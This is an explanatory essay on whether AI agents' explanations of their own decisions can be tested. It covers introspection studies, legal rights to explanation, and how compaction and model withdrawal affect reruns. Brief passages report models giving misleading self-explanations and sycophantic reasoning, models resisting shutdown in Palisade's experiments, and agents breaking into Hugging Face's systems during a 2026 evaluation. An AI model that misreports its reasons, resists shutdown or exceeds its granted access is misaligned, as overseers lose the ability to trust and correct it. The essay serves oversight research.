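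People have a similar problem. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often explain their own behaviour by working out what would plausibly have caused it, much as an onlooker would. In one of their studies, shoppers compared identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the one furthest to the right, but none gave its position as a reason. This doesn't show that language models go wrong in the same way, but it does suggest testing an agent's account of itself by comparing it with one from an outsider who has the same information.

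### How much an explanation helps

In 2023, Chen, Zhong and colleagues scored self-explanations by how well an observer could predict the model from them, and later researchers subtract what the observer could do unaided. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, also take account of how much room there was to improve. If $A_0$ is the observer's accuracy without the explanation and $A_1$ the accuracy with it, their score is

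$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0}$$

They call this the normalised simulatability gain. If an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, it adds 6 of the 20 points available, so the score is 30%. A negative score means the explanation misled the observer.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on yes-or-no questions, most of them drawn from real records, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is about to resign. For each question, they found another case in the same dataset that differed in at most two features. Five other language models then predicted the tested model's answer to the second case, with and without seeing its explanation of its first answer. The test covered 7,000 pairs of cases.

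Explanations from all 18 models helped on average, with scores from 11% to 37%. In absolute terms, they raised accuracy by 4 to 11 percentage points. Scores fell short of 100% partly because a model that answers inconsistently can't be predicted perfectly. But even a predictor that always knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would have scored 78%, while the model's explanations scored 36%.

Some explanations misled the predictors. Depending on the model, about 5% to 15% left all five predictors with the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and making it swerve into four women. It let the car continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Each model answered each question only once, so some of these reversals may be due to chance, but Claude Opus 4.5 did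 much the same on this question.

Scores also differed widely by subject. Across all the models, explanations scored 43% on a diabetes dataset and 6% on moral dilemmas. An earlier study, *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024), likewise found that faithfulness depended heavily on the model and the dataset, and concluded that people cannot generally trust self-explanations. A supervisor with one explanation of one refund cannot tell from the average score whether that explanation is misleading.

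Mayne and colleagues varied at random whether a model gave its answer or its explanation first, so their scores cover explanations given before the answer as well as after it. Their questions were also simple, with a short list of features and two possible answers. Karvonen and colleagues had less success when they asked two Qwen models, with 8 billion and 397 billion parameters, to explain behaviours that CHIVE had found in ordinary conversations. The explanations did not help any of five predictors, which varied in ability, to predict the effect of editing the prompt. The refund falls somewhere between these two tests, because the decision is simple but the conversation around it may be long and messy.

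### Does a model know more about itself than an outsider does?

The privileged access hypothesis is that a model can report on its own processing better than an outsider can. Binder, Chua and colleagues tested it in *Looking Inward* (2024) and found that a model could predict its own outputs more accurately than another model could predict them. The comparison is necessary because a model might predict itself correctly using general knowledge about how language models behave.

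Mayne and colleagues made a similar comparison with explanations. They replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer, and used predictors from outside both families. The model's own explanations scored higher in all five families, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 points, so the other model's explanations gave roughly 90% of the benefit. Some of the remaining advantage could come from hidden reasoning available only to the original model. Hidden reasoning can't account for all of it, because the Gemma models, which don't write any, also had an advantage of 1.7 points.

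Larger differences appear after training. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) added hints such as "Hint: B" to exam questions and recorded whether removing the hint changed Qwen3-8B's answer. They trained a copy of Qwen3-8B and a Llama model of the same size on the same data to predict these results. In another task, the models predicted what would happen if researchers replaced some of Qwen's activations with those from a different sentence. A prediction counted as correct only if it correctly stated both whether the answer would change and what the new answer would be.

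| Model predicting Qwen3-8B | Hint removed | Activations replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% | 5.0% |

The untrained model predicted in only 8.6% of cases that removing the hint would change its answer, although Li and colleagues had chosen the questions so that removing it changed the answer in about half. Without training, Qwen did not use whatever access it had to the cause of its answers.

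The 25-point gap on hints is good evidence that Qwen had an advantage over Llama, but Qwen may not have observed anything about its earlier decision. It could work out how it would answer without the hint and compare the two answers, whereas Llama would have to learn which exam questions Qwen gets wrong. This self-simulation could be just as useful to a supervisor, but it is a new prediction rather than a memory of what happened.

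### Reports that follow a change in behaviour

Training a model to explain itself also changes how it behaves, so the explanations it learns from may no longer be true of it. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, tested whether a trained model describes its present behaviour or simply repeats the old explanations. They minimised

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log p(e \mid q)\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[D_{KL}\big(p_0(y \mid x)\,\|\,p(y \mid x)\big)\right]$$

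The first term rewards the model for giving the recorded explanation $e$ in response to a question $q$ about its behaviour. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises it for answering ordinary inputs $x$ differently from the original model, $p_0$.

Even with the penalty, Qwen3-8B's behaviour changed somewhat. Guo and colleagues found that, where an accurate explanation of the new behaviour would differ from the recorded one, the model's reports matched the new behaviour 79% of the time for exam hints, 82% for moral judgements, and 63% for decisions to refuse a request. The model had never seen explanations of the new behaviour, so it can't have been reciting them. Without the penalty, its reports fitted the original model better than the changed one.

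The reports and the behaviour also seemed to depend on the same internal activity. When the researchers copied activations from one exam question into another, the changes that shifted the model's answer also tended to shift its report, with a correlation of 0.89. The correlation was 0.53 in the version trained without the penalty. This is evidence that a model's explanations can sometimes draw on the process behind its decisions, at least after training.

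Guo and colleagues even trained Qwen on explanations of Llama's behaviour, which agreed with explanations of Qwen's only 53% of the time. Qwen's reports still described its own behaviour more accurately than Llama's, although their accuracy fell from 88% to 69%. The method tolerates faulty training data better than one might expect. But each model learned a single task, and the question always named the possible cause. An agent that can say whether a particular hint mattered may still be unable to identify what in a long conversation led it to issue a refund.

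*Understanding AI from the Inside* also mentions a negative result by Song and colleagues (2026), who found that models were no better at predicting their own temperature setting than other models'. But temperature is a poor test of whether a model has access to its decisions, because it is a setting in the software that samples words from the network's output, not part of the network.

### From planted hints to ordinary behaviour

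Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, show how much a method's success can depend on the kind of cause. They train the reasoning a model writes before it answers, rather than a later account, but score it by the same standard of prediction. A second model reads the reasoning and predicts what the first would answer if the input were different. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning to state what influenced its answer, and training favours the rewritten version over the original.

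Hase and Potts trained the model to admit when a user's opinion influenced its answer, without training it to resist that influence. In one example, a woman asks whether it was wrong to eat her husband's doughnut, and the prompt adds that the user thinks the answer is no. Before training, the model answered no without giving the user's opinion as a reason. After training, it still answered no, but it wrote that the act was inconsiderate, that it would otherwise answer yes, and that it would adjust its response to match the user's view.

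With planted hints like this one, their method improved detection by about 35 points for the model gpt-oss-120b. The score, called the G-mean, combines the share of real influences that the second model detects with the share of false alarms it avoids:

$$\text{G-mean} = \sqrt{\text{true positive rate} \times (1 - \text{false positive rate})}$$

The gain was only about 2 points on more general changes, such as asking the same question about a different substance. That figure measures plain accuracy, so it isn't directly comparable with the 35. Hase and Potts also made the general test deliberately hard by keeping only altered questions on which the two models disagreed about the right answer. On two of the four datasets, the gain came from the model's answers becoming more predictable, not from better reasoning. Training on one kind of change did not help with the other, and it helped only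 a little with hints against an answer, such as a note marking an option as incorrect, where the score rose from 53% to 57%.

Karvonen and colleagues therefore trained models on the varied causes that CHIVE had found. After a model responded, they asked it whether a particular edit to the prompt would have changed its behaviour, and trained it to answer yes or no. Claude Opus had investigated the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, but the 397-billion-parameter Qwen model had investigated itself, so any improvement in the larger model could not come from imitating a stronger one. The training sets contained about 37,000 and 40,000 questions.

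Both models improved on new investigations, including some whose prompts came from a different source. They came within 0.03 AUROC of Claude Opus 4.8, an outside model that read the same transcripts. The training also carried over to planted hints, which it had not included. The table gives the share of cases in which each model said that removing the hint would change the answer.

| Model answering | User's opinion mattered | User's opinion didn't matter | Exam hint mattered | Exam hint didn't matter |
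|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 8B, untrained | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen 8B, trained | 82% | 9% | 83% | 53% |
| Opus, about Qwen 8B | 67% | 12% | 75% | 10% |
| Qwen 397B, untrained | 0% | 0% | 19% | 1% |
| Qwen 397B, trained | 11% | 0% | 45% | 1% |
| Opus, about Qwen 397B | 32% | 3% | 62% | 3% |

Without training, the small model nearly always answered yes, so its answers contained almost no information. Training made them much more useful for opinions and somewhat more useful for exam hints. After training, the large model answered yes more often, and those answers were almost always right. But it still answered no in 89% of the cases where the user's opinion had changed its verdict. If an agent like this said that it would have refused the refund without the sentence about the manager, an engineer could take that seriously, but she would learn very little if it said that the sentence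 had made no difference.

### Finding the cause without being told where to look

Karvonen and colleagues also trained the two Qwen models to answer questions that don't name a possible cause, such as a supervisor's "why did you do that?" The models had to give a full report listing causes, rejected hypotheses and the experiments behind each. On the hint tests, training raised the large model's accuracy in judging whether to blame the hint from 59% to 68%, while Opus scored 64%. The small model did not improve. After training, it blamed the user's opinion in 84% of the cases where the opinion had mattered and in 82% of those where it hadn't.

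On new investigations, the trained models' explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones. The explanations made confident claims about what specific edits would do, and these claims were often wrong. This is worrying because the training reports cite measured results, and a model that has learned their style can write explanations that read like experimental findings even when no one ran the experiments.

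These tests may understate what the models learned. When Karvonen and colleagues looked only at behaviours with one clear trigger, such as a particular phrase, the trained models mentioned the trigger more often than the untrained ones did. The researchers treat this result as preliminary because the same pipeline produced both the training data and the test.

Karvonen and colleagues also looked for privileged access and found none. They trained Qwen3-8B and a Llama model on about 24,000 questions about Qwen's behaviour, and then on questions about Llama's. In both cases, the other model predicted the behaviour as well as the model itself did. Li and colleagues had found that the same two models did have an advantage in predicting themselves, both for hints and for replaced activations, while Binder and colleagues had found no such advantage for hints with a different pair of models. Karvonen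 and colleagues suggest that the effect may be fragile, or that models need more training on varied behaviour before an advantage can appear.

So far, the evidence for privileged access is strongest in narrow tasks after special training. Mayne and colleagues found only a small advantage in a more natural comparison. Someone investigating a refund would therefore learn almost as much by having another capable model read the transcript as by asking the agent, and could compare the two answers. Agreement between them would be weak confirmation, since both may have picked the most plausible reason from the same text.

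### Judging explanations by their use

Herrewijnen and colleagues propose that researchers also judge self-explanations by their actionability, meaning whether they help people make better decisions and take effective action. They suggest that models could put technical findings into plain language, set out arguments for a person to evaluate, or present several points of view. They think self-explanations from agents that act without supervision could help developers find faults and help people contest decisions that affect them.

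Herrewijnen and colleagues argue in part that current tests of faithfulness suit language models badly. A model may give different answers to the same input, react to a missing comma, or rely on what it learned in training when researchers remove the evidence from the prompt. These are good objections to tests that compare one run with another, but weaker ones to tests that measure how often a behaviour occurs over many runs and include a harmless edit for comparison. Herrewijnen and colleagues themselves point out that if a model gives the same answer after the supposed evidence is removed, there is reason to doubt the explanation.

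They also write that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon", so they do not offer usefulness as a replacement for faithfulness. They consider self-explanations alone insufficient for fully autonomous agents in high-stakes work. Li and colleagues similarly say that people must check such reports by more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

Whether an unfaithful account is dangerous depends on how someone uses it. Suppose the agent says it paid a refund because the photo shows a crack. An auditor who wants to know whether the refund was justified can check the photo against the shop's rules, even if the crack had no influence on the agent. But if the agent actually paid because the customer claimed that a manager had approved, an engineer who takes the crack to be the cause might tighten the rules on photos, and the agent would go on paying customers who make that claim.

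## What does the law require an explanation of one decision to contain?

A person affected by an agent's decision usually can't rerun it to check the agent's explanation, as an engineer can. She learns only what the company chooses to tell her unless a law entitles her to more. Laws in the EU, the US and the UK give people that right for some automated decisions. Lawmakers mostly had credit scores and job applications in mind rather than agents, but the rules can also cover an agent that decides on loans or job applicants.

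The rules require explanations to be "meaningful" or "specific", but they don't require them to be falsifiable. Whether anyone could prove an explanation wrong depends on what it must contain and who has the means to check it.

### A refused phone contract

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Under Article 22, a company may make such a decision if, for example, it is necessary for a contract or the person has explicitly consented. The company must then let her give her point of view, have a human intervene and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) also entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

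Lawyers long disagreed about whether this phrase gives people a right to an explanation of individual decisions, but the Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that it does. The case began when a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a woman, CK, a contract costing €10 a month. Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment company, had automatically rated her a poor credit risk. When she asked why, the company replied that it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting". The score it sent her, however, suggested that her credit was very good.

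A court in Vienna had to decide what else the company had to tell CK, and appointed an expert. The expert thought she needed at least four things: the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. The expert also thought that, to let her check these, the company would have to supply a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers. The court then asked the Court of Justice whether an explanation must contain enough for the person to establish that the decision was really based on it, which is close to asking whether the explanation must be falsifiable.

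The judges did not answer that question separately. They ruled that CK could demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. The word "actually" means the explanation must be faithful, so a convincing account of some other procedure would not satisfy the ruling. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because few people could understand them. The company also can't refuse to explain on the grounds that its system is complicated.

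The Court of Justice suggested that it could be enough to tell CK how far a change in her data would have changed the result. Anyone who can run the system can easily test this kind of explanation, called a counterfactual. For example, if the company told CK that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one, someone could change that entry, recalculate the score and see whether she passes.

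CK could not do this. The judges distinguished between checking her data, which the GDPR separately entitles her to do, and understanding how the company used it. She could discover that the company had an old address for her, but not whether the address had affected her score. The judges did not adopt the expert's list of comparison scores, which might have let her find out. But they held that if the real assessment differed from the one she had received, the company would have to explain the difference, so a person can already challenge an explanation that contradicts the decision without needing a rerun.

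### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet argued that it could not tell CK more without revealing a trade secret. Austrian law generally denied people access to their data in such cases. The judges ruled that the GDPR does not allow this general exclusion. A company that claims a trade secret has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see.

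This lets someone other than the company check the explanation. The GDPR also lets data protection authorities demand all the information they need for their work. But the judgment doesn't require an authority to rerun the decision, and a confidential file containing a formula and a set of weights would help little with a language-model agent. To test the explanation, the authority would need the agent's input, the same version of the model and permission to run it many times.

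A true counterfactual can also leave out the cause that the person would most want to know. Suppose the support agent refuses a refund, and the company tells the customer that she would have received one if she had attached a photo. Reruns confirm this, but they might also show that the agent would have paid if her English had been better. A company that knew both facts could give her the less embarrassing one, and no test of that explanation would reveal the other.

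The GDPR probably would not cover this refund. The loss of a cheap lamp hardly seems significant, although refusing money owed to a customer could count as a legal effect. Article 22 may also not apply if an employee makes the final decision.

### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation. The current text of *Article 86*, on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, applies this right to decisions that an organisation makes based on output from certain high-risk systems. The decision must have legal effects on a person or affect her similarly, in a way that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers the systems listed in Annex III to the Act, except those that help to run critical infrastructure. The list includes systems for judging job applicants and creditworthiness, but not a shop's refund agent.

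Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also applies when a human makes the final decision. The organisation must clearly explain the system's role in reaching the decision and "the main elements of the decision". A recital to the Act adds that the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights (reproduced in Springlex, 2024).

An investigator could, in principle, test the explanation of the system's role. If a bank claims that its agent only summarised an application and that an employee made the decision, the investigator could give employees the same application with a different summary and compare their decisions. The requirement to explain "the main elements of the decision" is looser. It does not include the words "actually applied", which make the GDPR judgment so useful, so a bank could read it as asking for the considerations that support the refusal, whether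 or not they influenced the agent.

Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. According to a commentary from AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, the article will probably have limited practical effect, partly because the GDPR overshadows it.

The Act also requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under Article 12, the logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. Providers and the organisations that use the systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months, so someone who complains after seven months may find that the log no longer exists. For most systems, the Act does not specify which events to record. It also does not require enough detail to restore and rerun a decision, so a company could comply and still be unable to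 test its explanation.

In July 2026, the EU postponed many of these duties through the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Right to an explanation (Article 86) | 2 August 2026 |
| Classification of Annex III systems as high-risk | 2 December 2027 |
| Logging duties for those systems | 2 December 2027 |
| Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, even if already in use | 2 August 2030 |

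The Omnibus left the date for Article 86 unchanged, but the right depends on a classification that does not apply for another 16 months. An organisation could argue that none of its systems counts as high-risk yet, and a claimant could reply that the list in Annex III already identifies them as high-risk. So it is unclear whether anyone can rely on the right before December 2027.

The Act covers high-risk systems already on the market before its start date only if their design later changes significantly. The exception is systems used by public authorities, which have a 2030 deadline. A private bank could therefore keep using an unchanged system indefinitely outside the Act's rules, and its customers would have to rely on the GDPR.

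### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The US has had a narrower rule for decades. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that turns down an applicant must give her the specific, principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The lender can't simply say that she failed to meet its internal standards or reach the required score.

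The official commentary on Regulation B requires the reasons to describe accurately the factors that the lender "actually considered or scored". Under this rule, as under the European judgment, an explanation is false if it cites a sensible factor that played no part in the decision. But the notice can be very short. A lender may write "length of residence" without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant, and the commentary advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

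Such a notice gives her less to test than a counterfactual would. From "length of residence", she can't tell whether another year at her address would have been enough. The commentary also accepts more than one method of choosing the reasons from a scoring system. A lender may look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below people who only just passed, or furthest below all applicants. In this invented example, the two methods disagree:

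| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of residence | 10 | 18 | 14 |
| Existing debt | 20 | 25 | 32 |

Compared with people who just passed, she is 8 points short on residence and 5 on debt, so residence comes first. Her shortfalls against all applicants are 4 points on residence and 12 on debt, which puts debt first. Both orders are accurate because the "principal reason" depends on the comparison chosen. An investigator who didn't know which method the lender had used could not show that either order was wrong.

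The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the regulator, took the position in a May 2022 circular that a lender may not use a model so complex that the lender can't give specific and accurate reasons. The Bureau also warned that methods which approximate a model after the fact are acceptable only if the lender can check their accuracy. The circular is only the Bureau's reading of the law, and the Bureau can withdraw it, but the duty to give accurate reasons does not depend on it because that duty comes from the Act and the regulation.

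### Six kinds of explanation in the UK

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, published guidance with the Alan Turing Institute in 2020 that describes six kinds of explanation. Applied to a refused refund, they would cover:

- **Rationale:** why the agent refused.
- **Responsibility:** who developed and manages the agent, and whom the customer can ask for a human review.
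- **Data:** which information the agent used, such as the order record and the photo.
- **Fairness:** what the company did to prevent biased decisions.
- **Safety and performance:** how accurate, reliable and secure the agent is.
- **Impact:** how the agent's decisions might affect the customer and others.

Only the rationale explains why the agent refused the customer's request. The company could give her the other five truthfully and in detail without knowing what caused the decision. Those five can still be valuable. For example, a customer who wants her money back may find the name of a person who can overrule the agent more useful than an accurate account of the agent's behaviour.

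The other five can also be proved wrong, mostly without rerunning anything. If the company claims the agent used only the order record and the photo, a log showing that it also opened her past complaints would refute the claim. But the log would not show whether the complaints affected the decision.

### Does an explanation show that the decision was wrong?

People often want an explanation to help them get a decision reversed. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, argue that common explanation methods are poorly suited to this. They distinguish contesting a decision from recourse, in which a person accepts that the decision was correct and asks what she could change to get a different one. For example, telling a rejected loan applicant to pay off her other loan and apply again is useful for recourse, but gives her no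 reason to think the bank made a mistake.

Their argument starts from the decision-maker's own standards. A bank might approve a loan if the probability of repayment is above a threshold $\tau$. For an applicant whose true details are $x$, the correct decision depends on the true probability $p(x)$. The bank knows neither for certain, and has only the details on file, $\tilde{x}$, and its model's estimate, $\hat{p}$:

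$$\text{correct: approve if } p(x) > \tau \qquad\qquad \text{actual: approve if } \hat{p}(\tilde{x}) > \tau$$

To contest a decision on this basis, the applicant has to show that the two rules give different answers in her case. A counterfactual explanation may show that the bank would have approved someone almost identical to her, but that does not prove the bank treated her wrongly. Suppose the threshold is 0.80, and the model gives her a probability of 0.70 and the other person 0.81. If the true probability for both is 0.75, the bank was right to refuse her and would have been wrong to approve the other person.

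LIME, another common method, fits a simple model to the system's behaviour around one case to show which way each factor pushes the result. It might show that asking for a larger loan raises an applicant's chance of approval. This suggests that the system's estimates are wrong somewhere near her case, but its estimate for her could still be on the correct side of the threshold. Freiesleben and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about Anchors, a method that looks for conditions sufficient to produce the decision. All three methods, combined with people's intuitions, can at best show that the system makes errors somewhere near the case being explained.

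They identify three kinds of evidence that give better grounds for reversal:

- **Incorrect information.** The bank has the wrong salary on file, and the right one would change the decision.
- **Conflicting models.** Other models with equally good support disagree about this person, so the refusal depends on an arbitrary choice between them.
- **Neglected evidence.** Something the model did not consider would overturn the result, such as dated drafts that show a student accused of cheating wrote her own essay.

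Freiesleben and colleagues argue that EU law already gives people rights to some of this evidence. One example is the right to check one's own data, which the court confirmed in CK's case. Reruns could also supply something like the second kind of evidence. If an agent is rerun from the same point and refuses a loan half the time, the applicant can reasonably object that chance decided her application.

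Their result is narrower than the title suggests, because they ask only whether the decision was correct by the decision-maker's standards and set aside objections to those standards. A person may instead object to the grounds for the decision. If a lender refuses a woman it would have approved had she been a man, she has a serious complaint whatever her true probability of repayment, and a counterfactual is the evidence she needs.

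### Justification instead of explanation

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, question whether people should demand explanations at all. They argue that explanation methods such as LIME are supposed to give a system's real reasons but produce a rationalisation. LIME fits a straight line to a small part of a curved boundary. The line may reproduce the decision to refuse Steve a loan, but the line for another applicant, Stacey, would be different, and neither describes the model as a whole. They propose that organisations instead justify the decision itself, by giving reasons that show it was right.

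Two of their examples show that understanding a system is neither necessary nor sufficient for trusting it. Doctors trust paracetamol because of trials and the institutions that supervise medicines, although nobody fully understands how it works. Conversely, nobody should trust an organ allocation program that lowers a patient's chances by a tenth if he drives a red sports car, even if the program is otherwise fair and is simple enough for everyone to understand.

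Babic and colleagues also compare an automated decision to a ruling under appeal. An American appeal judge typically accepts the facts the trial court found and checks whether the stated reasons are sound, without investigating what actually motivated the trial judge. They conclude that people can trust a reliable and justifiable system even if nobody can explain it.

Their proposal is practical because an auditor can check a justification against the facts and the rules without access to the model. It also suits questions such as whether a policy for allocating organs is fair, which no account of the program's calculations could settle. But a justification can be sound even if the agent decided on other grounds, as with the refund for the cracked lamp.

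The red sports car example shows the problem with relying on justification alone. Everyone in the example can see the rule about the car, but if the program were opaque, a hospital could probably find a respectable medical reason for passing over any particular patient, and each justification might survive review. Statistics on many patients could reveal the pattern, but a patient who wanted to know whether he was denied an organ because of his car would need to know what the program would have done if he didn't own it.

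The comparison with an appeal is also weaker than it looks. Appeal judges can usually disregard a trial judge's motives because other rules, such as those on bribery and conflicts of interest, guard against bad ones. If the trial judge turned out to have taken a bribe, the ruling would not stand even if its written reasons were sound.

Babic and colleagues argue well against approximations like LIME, but their argument does not apply to every method of explanation. Rerunning a decision with one thing changed measures what the agent itself does, not what a simpler model of it does. Discrimination law often makes this test necessary. Suppose an agent refuses a loan to a woman whose income is below the lender's limit, but approves men with the same income. The refusal follows the lender's rules but is still discriminatory. An auditor who only compared her income with the limit would miss this,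 but rerunning the application with only her sex changed would reveal it.

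## Can a decision still be explained after the agent has changed?

A customer may dispute a decision months after the agent made it, and a court may not hear the case for years. By then, the company may have switched to a newer model, rewritten the prompt and deleted its logs. Even for high-risk systems, EU law requires companies to keep logs for only six months. An engineer can read whatever records survive, but she can rerun the decision only if she can restore what produced it.

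### What has to survive

Several things together fixed the decision to refund the lamp, and losing any of them makes certain explanations impossible to test. (Retrieved documents are texts that a search tool has copied into the agent's input.)

| What the company has lost | An explanation that nobody can then test |
|---|---|
| Model weights | This agent would have refused without the sentence about the manager |
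| Prompt | The agent chose a refund because the prompt mentioned refunds before replacements |
| Tool versions | A fault in the order lookup, since repaired, hid part of the record |
| Memory | A note from an earlier conversation made the agent more generous |
| Retrieved documents | The agent relied on an outdated copy of the refund rules |
| Random state | With the same random draws, this run would have ended in a refusal without the sentence |
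| Surroundings | If the agent had searched for the approval earlier, it would have found none and refused |

Losing the weights limits an explanation most, because every claim about what the agent would have done depends on them. The engineer could run the same test on a newer model, but the result would describe that model, which might behave very differently. In Palisade's shutdown experiments, some models resisted shutdown often and others hardly at all under the same instructions.

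Losing the random state does the least, because the engineer can still compare behaviour rates over many runs.

Four of the other losses matter less if the company saved the exact text the model received just before it acted. That text contains the prompt, the retrieved documents, any notes from memory and the results of earlier tool calls. With the text, the weights and the sampling settings, the engineer can test what the agent would have done at that moment if the text had been different. To answer questions about earlier steps, the engineer still needs an accurate replay of the tools and databases.

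An auditor needs none of this to check whether the refund was justified, as long as the photo and the shop's rules survive.

### Agents that replace their own history

An agent can also lose part of its history while it is still working. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and long inputs are expensive. When the history gets too long, the software has a model summarise it, then removes most of the original text from the agent's input. The agent continues from the summary. This process is called compaction. According to *RECAP* (2026), the summary is meant to include the agent's progress, key observations and possible next steps.

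Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, write the process as a rule. Let $z_t$ be the text the agent has in front of it at step $t$, $B$ the maximum length, $\mathcal{C}$ the summariser, and $\oplus$ the operation of adding text to the end:

$$\bar{z}_{t+1} = z_t \oplus (a_t, o_t), \qquad z_{t+1} = \begin{cases} \bar{z}_{t+1} & \text{if } |\bar{z}_{t+1}| \le B \\ \mathcal{C}(\bar{z}_{t+1}; B) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

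$z_t$ is the same as the full history $h_t$ only until the first compaction. After that, each new summary condenses the previous summary and whatever has happened since. If one summary leaves out a detail, later summaries can't restore it unless the agent comes across it again.

Suppose the conversation about the lamp was long, and the software compacted it into a summary before the agent decided to pay. The summary might read "Lamp arrived cracked, manager approved refund," which presents the customer's claim as fact. An engineer who reads the full log might conclude that the agent believed the customer, but nothing in the agent's input showed that the approval was only the customer's claim.

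The summary also makes the explanation harder to test. If the engineer deletes the sentence about the manager from the customer's original message and leaves the summary as it is, the refund rate won't change, because the agent no longer has the original message. She could wrongly conclude that the sentence had no effect. To test its effect, she has to delete it and have the model rewrite the summary many times, since the model may write a different one each time. If she only wants to know how the wording of the actual summary affected the decision, she can edit the summary directly.

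The model that writes the summaries therefore needs to be preserved too. In *CompactionRL* (2026), a better summariser raised an agent's accuracy on a set of programming tasks from 49.0% to 55.5%. Some alternatives to compaction are easier to audit. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) mentions a plug-in that keeps, shortens or removes old tool results without rewriting them. Such a tool can still delete something important, but it doesn't add new claims.

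### What a new summary does to the next action

Min and colleagues measured how compaction changes an agent's behaviour. They ran the model MiniMax-M3 in AppWorld, the simulated world of everyday apps that Liu and Lu used in their replay tests. The same model wrote the summaries.

The largest experiment started from 590 points where compaction had occurred, with the apps restored to their state at each point. The agent then continued for up to five actions, either with the text it had before compaction or with the new summary and the most recent turn, for a total of 4,640 continuations. With the new summary, the agent's first action was blocked or caused an error about 11 more times per 100 continuations than with the earlier text. The agent also repeated earlier tool calls more often, by about 3 per 100 at the first action, and the difference was larger at the second.

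These figures measure the effect of one more summary, which replaces the full history only at a first compaction. At later compactions, the earlier text already began with a summary. Min and colleagues ran five continuations of each kind at first compactions and three at later ones. If every planned run took place, 275 of the 590 points were first compactions, where the agent without the new summary still had the full history.

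A separate experiment did use the full history as the standard. At each decision point, the researchers gave the agent different versions of its past and sampled 24 next actions from each, without carrying any of them out. They then measured how far the resulting choices were from those the agent made with the full history, using the total variation distance, corrected for sampling noise:

$$TV(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a |P(a) - Q(a)|$$

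The distance is 0 if the agent chooses each action equally often in both cases, and 1 if its choices never overlap.

| What the agent had | Average distance from full-history behaviour |
|---|---|
| Previous summary, with newer events word for word | 0.149 |
| Updated summary that includes the newer events | 0.233 |
| Previous summary, without the newer events | 0.289 |

So the updated summary preserved some of the influence of recent events, but much less than the original text did. A distance of 0.233 means that about 23% of the probability moved to different actions. An explanation that cites the full history may therefore describe an agent that would have made a different choice than the one that acted.

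The last step of a task shows how this could mislead an investigator. Min and colleagues examined the point at which the agent should stop because its work is finished. With a limit of 2,000 tokens, the agent stopped in 44.6% of samples when it had its actual summary, and in 66.6% when it had the full history. If an investigator reran the decision from the full log to find out why the agent kept going, the agent would usually stop. The original behaviour would then look like bad luck, even though the agent kept going in most samples when it had its actual summary.

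Summarizing old text can work better than dropping it. With the same small limit, agents that used summaries completed 72.8% of their tasks, while agents whose software dropped the oldest text completed 42.2%. With larger limits, dropping the oldest text did as well or slightly better.

Min and colleagues call the study preliminary. The measurements come from one model in one simulated environment, where the agent can look up most lost facts again. The researchers also couldn't fully separate facts that the summary omitted or distorted from facts that it kept but the agent failed to use. Still, the results are a good reason to save each summary as well as the original history. An investigator needs the summaries to see which text the agent still had, and the history to see what the summaries left out.

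### Withdrawn models

Many companies use models that run on a developer's servers, so they never have the weights. If the developer withdraws the model, a company that has saved every prompt and summary still can't rerun its agent. But anyone who keeps a copy of a model with public weights can go on using it.

In November 2025, Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. The commitment makes reruns possible in principle, but it doesn't give outside investigators the right to run a preserved model.

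An incident in July 2026 shows why access matters. While OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, hundreds of its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research. They estimate that about 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

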